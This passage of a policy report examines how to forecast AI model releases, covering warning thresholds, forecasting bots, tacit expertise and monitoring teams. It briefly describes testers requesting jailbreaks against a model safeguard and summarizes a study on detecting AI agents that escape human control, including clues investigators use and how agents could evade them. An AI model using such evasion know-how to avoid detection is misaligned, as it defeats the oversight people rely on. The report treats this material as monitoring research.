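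A forecast with a fixed deadline should also fall as days pass without a release. At six releases a year, the chance of a release before the deadline is 21 per cent with 14 days left and 11 per cent with seven left, before adjusting for missing signals. Forecasters who don't lower their estimate as the deadline approaches will overestimate the chance of a release.

### How high the probability must be before warning

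The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. With a probability p of release, a warning wastes the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and silence incurs the cost of a miss with probability p. Warning is the cheaper choice once p passes this point:

**warning threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)**

In another example with invented numbers, a hospital's cyber-defence team believes that if a powerful new model comes out while the hospital's public servers are unpatched, attackers will have an extra 5 per cent chance of causing a $4 million breach, an expected loss of $200,000. Overtime to finish the patches sooner costs $60,000 and would prevent that loss. A false alarm wastes the $60,000, while a miss has a net cost of $140,000 because the hospital suffers the loss but saves the overtime. The threshold for paying overtime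 is therefore a 60 ÷ 200, or 30 per cent, chance of release. The base rate of 21 per cent is below the threshold, but the testers' report in the worked example raises the probability above it.

The hospital also has an old booking system that it can't patch. The expected loss is the same, but the only protection is to take the system offline for two weeks, which would cost $150,000, so the threshold is 75 per cent. If the team counts the code trace as independent, it calculates a probability of 86 per cent and shuts the system down. If the trace only repeated the testers' leak, the correct probability is 65 per cent, and the shutdown costs on average $20,000 more than it saves.

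Some precautions are cheap enough to take without a warning. If the overtime had cost only $30,000, the threshold would have been 15 per cent, which is below the base rate, so the team should have patched faster all year.

Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more events but adds false alarms, as Fan and colleagues' test of combined Polymarket prices shows. A threshold of a 50 per cent chance of an event within seven days caught 18.8 per cent of the cases in which one followed, and 44.5 per cent of the warnings were right. When the threshold was lowered to catch half of the cases, only 26.5 per cent of the warnings were right, as mentioned earlier. Given the size of their sample, the lower threshold caught about 150 more cases and added about 570 false alarms, or nearly four for each extra case caught. That is worthwhile if a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, but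 not if it does only twice as much. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should also allow for officials taking the next warning less seriously.

### Do indicator lists and structured methods help?

In *Combating Surprise*, published by the CIA, Batchelder recently proposed a fixed procedure intended to make intelligence analysts' forecasts more accurate. Analysts would work out the pathway of steps or conditions that must come before an event, then judge how likely the event is from what the other side is doing. Batchelder based the technique on declassified accounts of intelligence successes, post-mortems of failures and personal experience.

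Those sources are good for deciding what to watch but poor for deciding how much a completed step should change a forecast, because few people write post-mortems of years when nothing happened. North Korea's restored test tunnel would have satisfied almost every item on a list of preparations, yet more than four years later the country had still not conducted a test. To estimate likelihood ratios from a list compiled from past attacks, forecasters also need a matching record of false starts.

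There is better evidence for simple arithmetic, at least on market prices. In the test by Fan and colleagues, combining the prices of several contracts raised the share of correct warnings to 26.5 per cent, from 21.1 per cent with a single contract's price. The rule for combining them was fixed in advance and needed no training, yet it did better than a machine-learning model given many more features of the same prices. The gain is modest and concerns strikes and ceasefires rather than software, but it came from using all the available prices consistently.

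Release forecasters are well placed to run such tests themselves because their questions settle often. Anthropic alone settled twelve release questions in a year, whereas Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts of artificial general intelligence have too few settled outcomes to show whose probabilities are reliable. A team could record its probabilities with and without an indicator list and compare the two sets of Brier scores after a year or two, though differences between good methods would take longer to show up.

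### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do much of this work about as well as professionals. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

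Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. But some of the benchmark's questions come with a market price, so a system can do well partly by staying close to that price. This would help less with a release contract that hardly anyone has traded.

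de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind. A year earlier the author, a forecaster, had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By 20 August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and a bot was in first place. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but the rankings are public.

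The best individuals still have an edge in some settings. In Metaculus' summer comparison, four of the ten professionals took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, ahead of every bot. The choice of which bots to combine also matters. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question below the professionals, so averaging many mediocre forecasts was much worse than averaging ten good ones.

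These contests cover many subjects, and none of the results is specific to model releases. An AI system could check catalogues, registers and code every hour and recalculate the probability each time, which would be too tedious for a human team. Its users should still score its release forecasts separately from its other forecasts.

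## What expertise would a monitoring team need?

A monitoring team needs someone who knows what is normal in permits, images and catalogues and can recognise when something is unusual, whether a person or an AI system does the daily checks. A new name in a cloud catalogue means little to an analyst who doesn't know how often the company adds names, what form they usually take, and how many never led to a release. This skill is hard to teach and easily lost because experienced people often haven't written down what they know.

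### Knowledge that is hard to write down

This is usually called tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (*Tacit Knowing*, 1962) points out that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance. His medical example is closer to monitoring. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students cannot use the lists until they have practised at the bedside. Naturalists also learn to identify species by practising under a teacher. An analyst who picks out chillers on a roof has much the same skill.

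In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) studied how scientists pass on such knowledge. His example is an experiment that measures how slowly a sapphire crystal's vibrations die away. A Moscow team had reported remarkable results for about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat them. Glasgow researchers spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced the result. The Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, after the physicist returned for another week.

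Collins gives several reasons why written instructions may not be enough. Experts may keep a trick secret, or a journal may have no room for it. An expert may not realise what a beginner needs to be told, while the beginner doesn't know what to ask. Some things have to be pointed at or felt, and experts can have useful habits they have never noticed.

The visits also created trust. After watching the physicist work, the Glasgow team believed the Russian results before they had seen one themselves, and they kept believing when a crystal he had left them turned out to be poor. They were right to believe the results, but a monitoring team that judged its members only by impressions could trust a bad analyst for just as long.

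In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge: knowledge that people could write down but haven't, bodily skills, and knowledge that people get only by belonging to a group. Release watchers could write down much of what they know, such as the order in which a company updates its apps and catalogues. Judging whether an OpenAI employee's post is a joke depends more on having spent time among the people who write and read such posts.

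MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, only about 50 people had reached that level.

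The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. Livermore was also trying new designs and materials, so the failures are not a clean test of what documents can teach. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably delays a weapons programme and makes it more expensive, but does not stop it.

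Release forecasting should be much quicker to learn, since forecasters often find out within weeks whether they were right. Someone who already knows a related field would need perhaps one to two years.

### What the work involves

The table lists six common tasks and the mistakes a beginner might make.

| Task | What a beginner may assume | What an experienced analyst checks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify cooling equipment in an image | Large fans mean cooling towers | The shape of the units, and whether the resulting power is plausible for the building |
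| Read an air permit | The backup generators match the site's full power | How much of the site they cover, and whether the plan is still current |
| Convert an announcement into computing power | Everyone counts chips the same way | Whether the figure refers to single processors or pairs |
| Interpret a codename | A new name means a new model | Whether testers are attacking a safeguard on an old model |
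| Apply a developer's naming and launch habits | A date in a model's name is its launch date | How earlier names compared with their release dates |
| Weigh a reporter or leaker | A famous source is a reliable one | The source's record on this kind of claim |

Analysts can make large errors when interpreting permits and chip counts. Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at its peak, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup capacity. Generators totalling 100 MW could belong to a 100 MW site or, if they cover a third of the load, to a 300 MW one. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 processors, but people in the industry often use its name when counting single processors. An analyst who mistook single processors for pairs at Colossus 2 would have estimated 556,000 H100-equivalents for the first cluster instead of 278,000.

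Even good sources can disagree, and someone has to choose between them. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147. That is below the range's midpoint of about 165, so the choice depended on which sources Epoch's researchers trusted most.

To interpret codenames, a monitoring team would need someone who knows how developers test their models. For a name like Neptune, which may have referred to a safeguard, an analyst would want to know whether the developer had asked testers for jailbreaks or for opinions on the answers, and whether those answers differed from the current model's.

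A monitoring team would need to score leakers separately on each kind of claim. For example, TestingCatalog's reports on Anthropic's codenames deserve more weight for the names than for the dates. A short record can also mislead. Someone whose claims are right half the time has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, so among 20 such leakers, three or four would look impressive by chance.

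### Specialists outside the team

No small team can have every skill it needs. Grabo argues that warning should not be left to a few specialists, because an expert in an obscure subject may be the first to notice something abnormal. The evidence may never reach the warning staff, or they may not recognize its significance if it does. For instance, the two people who found the Claude Mythos draft were security researchers rather than release forecasters.

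A monitoring team should know a cooling engineer, a power grid planner, a programmer who maintains a widely used AI library, and a trademark lawyer. It should also tell them which developments to report. Otherwise, the engineer may not realize that an unusually large order for chillers could matter.

Grabo also wanted some analysts to be free from daily reporting. In her view, the most accurate warnings tend to come from a detailed review of weeks or months of evidence, not from the latest news. Trackers who post each new codename within the hour have little time for such a review, so at least one member of the team should have no daily deadlines.

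### How open-source investigators work

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from fields including open-source investigation, cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety. The interviews covered detecting AI systems that escape human control, not forecasting releases, but some of the methods would carry over.

Several interviewees check whether the timing of an account's activity looks human. One AI agent, for example, had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. The interviewees expected this clue to stop working, since a developer can instruct an agent to work only during office hours. They also check for email records and accounts elsewhere. A person who has none now seems suspicious, though investigators treat this only as a reason to look further.

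The advice most relevant to release forecasting was to treat AI companies as interested parties. Bollinger and colleagues extend this to safety reports, which can be accurate and still serve a company's competitive interests. A forecaster should therefore ask what a developer gains from announcing a delay or describing an unreleased model as dangerous.

Interviewees also wanted teams with mixed backgrounds. Investigators know how to check sources but may know little about machine learning, and AI researchers often have the opposite problem. Bollinger and colleagues found that neither community trains people in both skills, and recommend joint exercises and temporary staff exchanges.

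The researchers did the study in twelve weeks while working other jobs. They interviewed people from the communities that were easiest to reach, and they describe their frameworks as exploratory. The interviews are useful evidence of what practitioners do and worry about, but they don't show that the same methods would predict what an AI company will do next.

### Gaining skill and losing it

Intelligence agencies have long argued about whether analysis is a science that can be taught in class or an art that takes a career to learn. *Strategic Warning and Anticipating Surprise* (Kilroy and Brooks, 2018) asks whether a 22-year-old graduate could replace an analyst with 22 years' experience. The CIA's basic course for new analysts lasts 16 weeks, so analysts presumably learn much of the job afterwards. Kilroy and Brooks also worry that some university courses rely too heavily on structured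 techniques, such as scoring evidence against several hypotheses, and neglect critical thinking. One instructor they interviewed runs his graduate course like an art studio, where students attempt difficult tasks, fail and try again.

Trainees could practice release forecasting on past cases, since there are plenty of them. For example, a trainee could receive everything that was public on 5 May 2026 and forecast what Anthropic would announce at its conference the next day. Many people expected a new model, but none came. The trainee could then make live forecasts alongside an experienced analyst, with each recording a probability before they compare reasons. When they disagree, the analyst may have to explain reasoning they have never had to explain before.

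Recruits from universities may find the work uncomfortable. Grabo observes that the more rigorous people's academic training, the harder they may find it to reach a judgement on inadequate evidence. Scored probabilities help because a forecaster can give a probability of 60 per cent today and revise it tomorrow.

The team should also write a short review of every miss, every false alarm, and any correct forecast made for the wrong reason. Someone other than the forecaster should write it, because Grabo warns that analysts are very reluctant to change a view they have put in print, which she calls "pride of previous position". She adds that before nearly every warning failure somebody was right but did not get a proper hearing. This is a good reason to record and score dissenters' forecasts too. It doesn't justify siding with dissenters in general, because the finding comes from failures,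 in which the prevailing view was wrong by definition.

Much of this skill is lost when people leave. If each analyst has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year, a skill held by only one analyst has a 49 per cent chance of being lost within three years. If two analysts have it and leave independently, the chance falls to 24 per cent. Budget cuts can cause the same loss faster. When American officials closed the Watch Committee in 1975, they also substantially reduced its research staff.

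A team's expertise can become outdated even if no one leaves. An analyst who assumed that GPT-5.5 would take as long as GPT-4 to go from the end of training to release would have forecast its release about six months too late. The team should therefore record when each rule in its notes was last checked against a release.

### How much AI systems can take over

AI systems can already do much of the searching. Epoch uses them to find permit databases and the documents inside, though its staff still inspect some by hand. Bollinger and colleagues similarly recommend that AI sort the large volume of public material and people judge whatever it flags.

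Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle here than it might seem. An image-recognition system learns from labelled examples, much as Polanyi's medical students learn from patients, so nobody has to write down the rules. But it needs enough examples, and there are few gigawatt data centres. It also can't learn what nobody has recorded, such as an engineer's private remark that a site's transformers are late, so the team needs people who know such engineers.

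The best AI systems now do about as well as professional forecasters in general forecasting contests, so the team should use AI forecasts alongside its own. A named person should still decide when to issue a warning, because readers need someone to be accountable for it.

Handing the searching over to an AI system could prevent trainees from learning. A trainee who sees only flagged items never sees the hundreds of routine permits and catalogue entries that would teach her what is normal. The team could give trainees a random sample of the items the system rejected, which would also test the system. If none of 100 sampled items is important, probably fewer than 3 per cent of all the rejected items are.

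The best AI systems also come from the companies the team would be watching. Bollinger and colleagues answer a related concern by distinguishing AI that assists human analysts from AI that makes decisions for them, but the team would depend on a supplier in either case. A team that watches Anthropic could repeat important searches with another company's model. It could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, which would keep its questions private.

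### Who could do the work

Government agencies, research institutes, companies and hobbyists already do parts of this work.

| Who | Access | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Confidential notices, early access to some models, classified information | Avoid surprise, but keep the companies' cooperation | Legislatures and auditors, though the public can't check most forecasts |
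| A public research institute | Public records, purchased images, voluntary interviews | Be accurate, and satisfy funders | Published methods and scores |
| Commercial analysts | Public records, paid data, industry contacts | Give clients an advantage | Paying clients |
| Hobbyist trackers | App code, catalogues, tips | Be first and attract attention | Their reputation, if anyone keeps score |

Governments have the best access, but some of it depends on goodwill. Bollinger and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release because developers trust it, and that such institutes cannot force companies to cooperate. A close relationship with developers can also make officials reluctant to criticise them.

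A research institute looks like the best choice for producing forecasts that the public can use. It can publish its record, and unlike a commercial firm, it doesn't need to reserve its best warnings for customers. It should probably refuse confidential notices, because staff who had seen one would struggle to publish a forecast without hinting at it. Hobbyists would still be a valuable source of tips, and the institute could record failed leads, which hobbyists seldom do.

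Five or six people might be enough to start. One would cover images and permits, another contracts and company filings, and a third software and model testing. The team would also need a statistician to score its forecasts and an experienced editor with the authority to hold back a weak warning.

A monitoring team's funding would affect how much readers trust its results. Bollinger and colleagues recommend that a body monitoring AI developers rely mainly on philanthropy, limit the share that any one donor provides, and count AI company money as industry funding even when it arrives through an intermediary. They acknowledge that foundations don't answer to voters and can change their priorities quickly. A release-monitoring team would especially need stable funding, because it takes years of scored forecasts to show whether its methods work.

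### Would public monitoring encourage secrecy?

Developers who read a monitoring team's reports will learn which traces reveal their preparations. Bollinger and colleagues face the same problem with AI systems that might evade detection, so they published their general framework but reserved the detailed detection signatures for restricted groups of practitioners.

Publishing a trace does more harm when the developer can easily hide it. A company can change a test name in minutes, so an article explaining which settings file reveals new models may make that file useless by the next day. The company can't easily hide a substation, and it must still apply for permits. A team could explain its work on data centres openly and withhold the software traces, which are easier to hide, until after each release. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full forecast on the day it was made,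 to prove later that it hadn't changed its reasoning.

Rivals would gain less than the objection suggests, because a large company or a government can buy the same satellite images and search the same catalogues. Public forecasts would mostly help people who have no analysts of their own, such as most hospitals' cyber-defence teams.

The objection is more serious for training runs, since news of one could push a rival state to start its own. But states also race when they know too little about their rivals. Dennis points out that the United States built the atomic bomb believing it was racing Germany, which had decided against a comparable project at about the time President Roosevelt gave his initial approval in October 1941. Accurate monitoring can show that a feared competitor is not racing. If the evidence points to a particular run, the team could delay publication by a few weeks, as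 the European Commission could with its notices.
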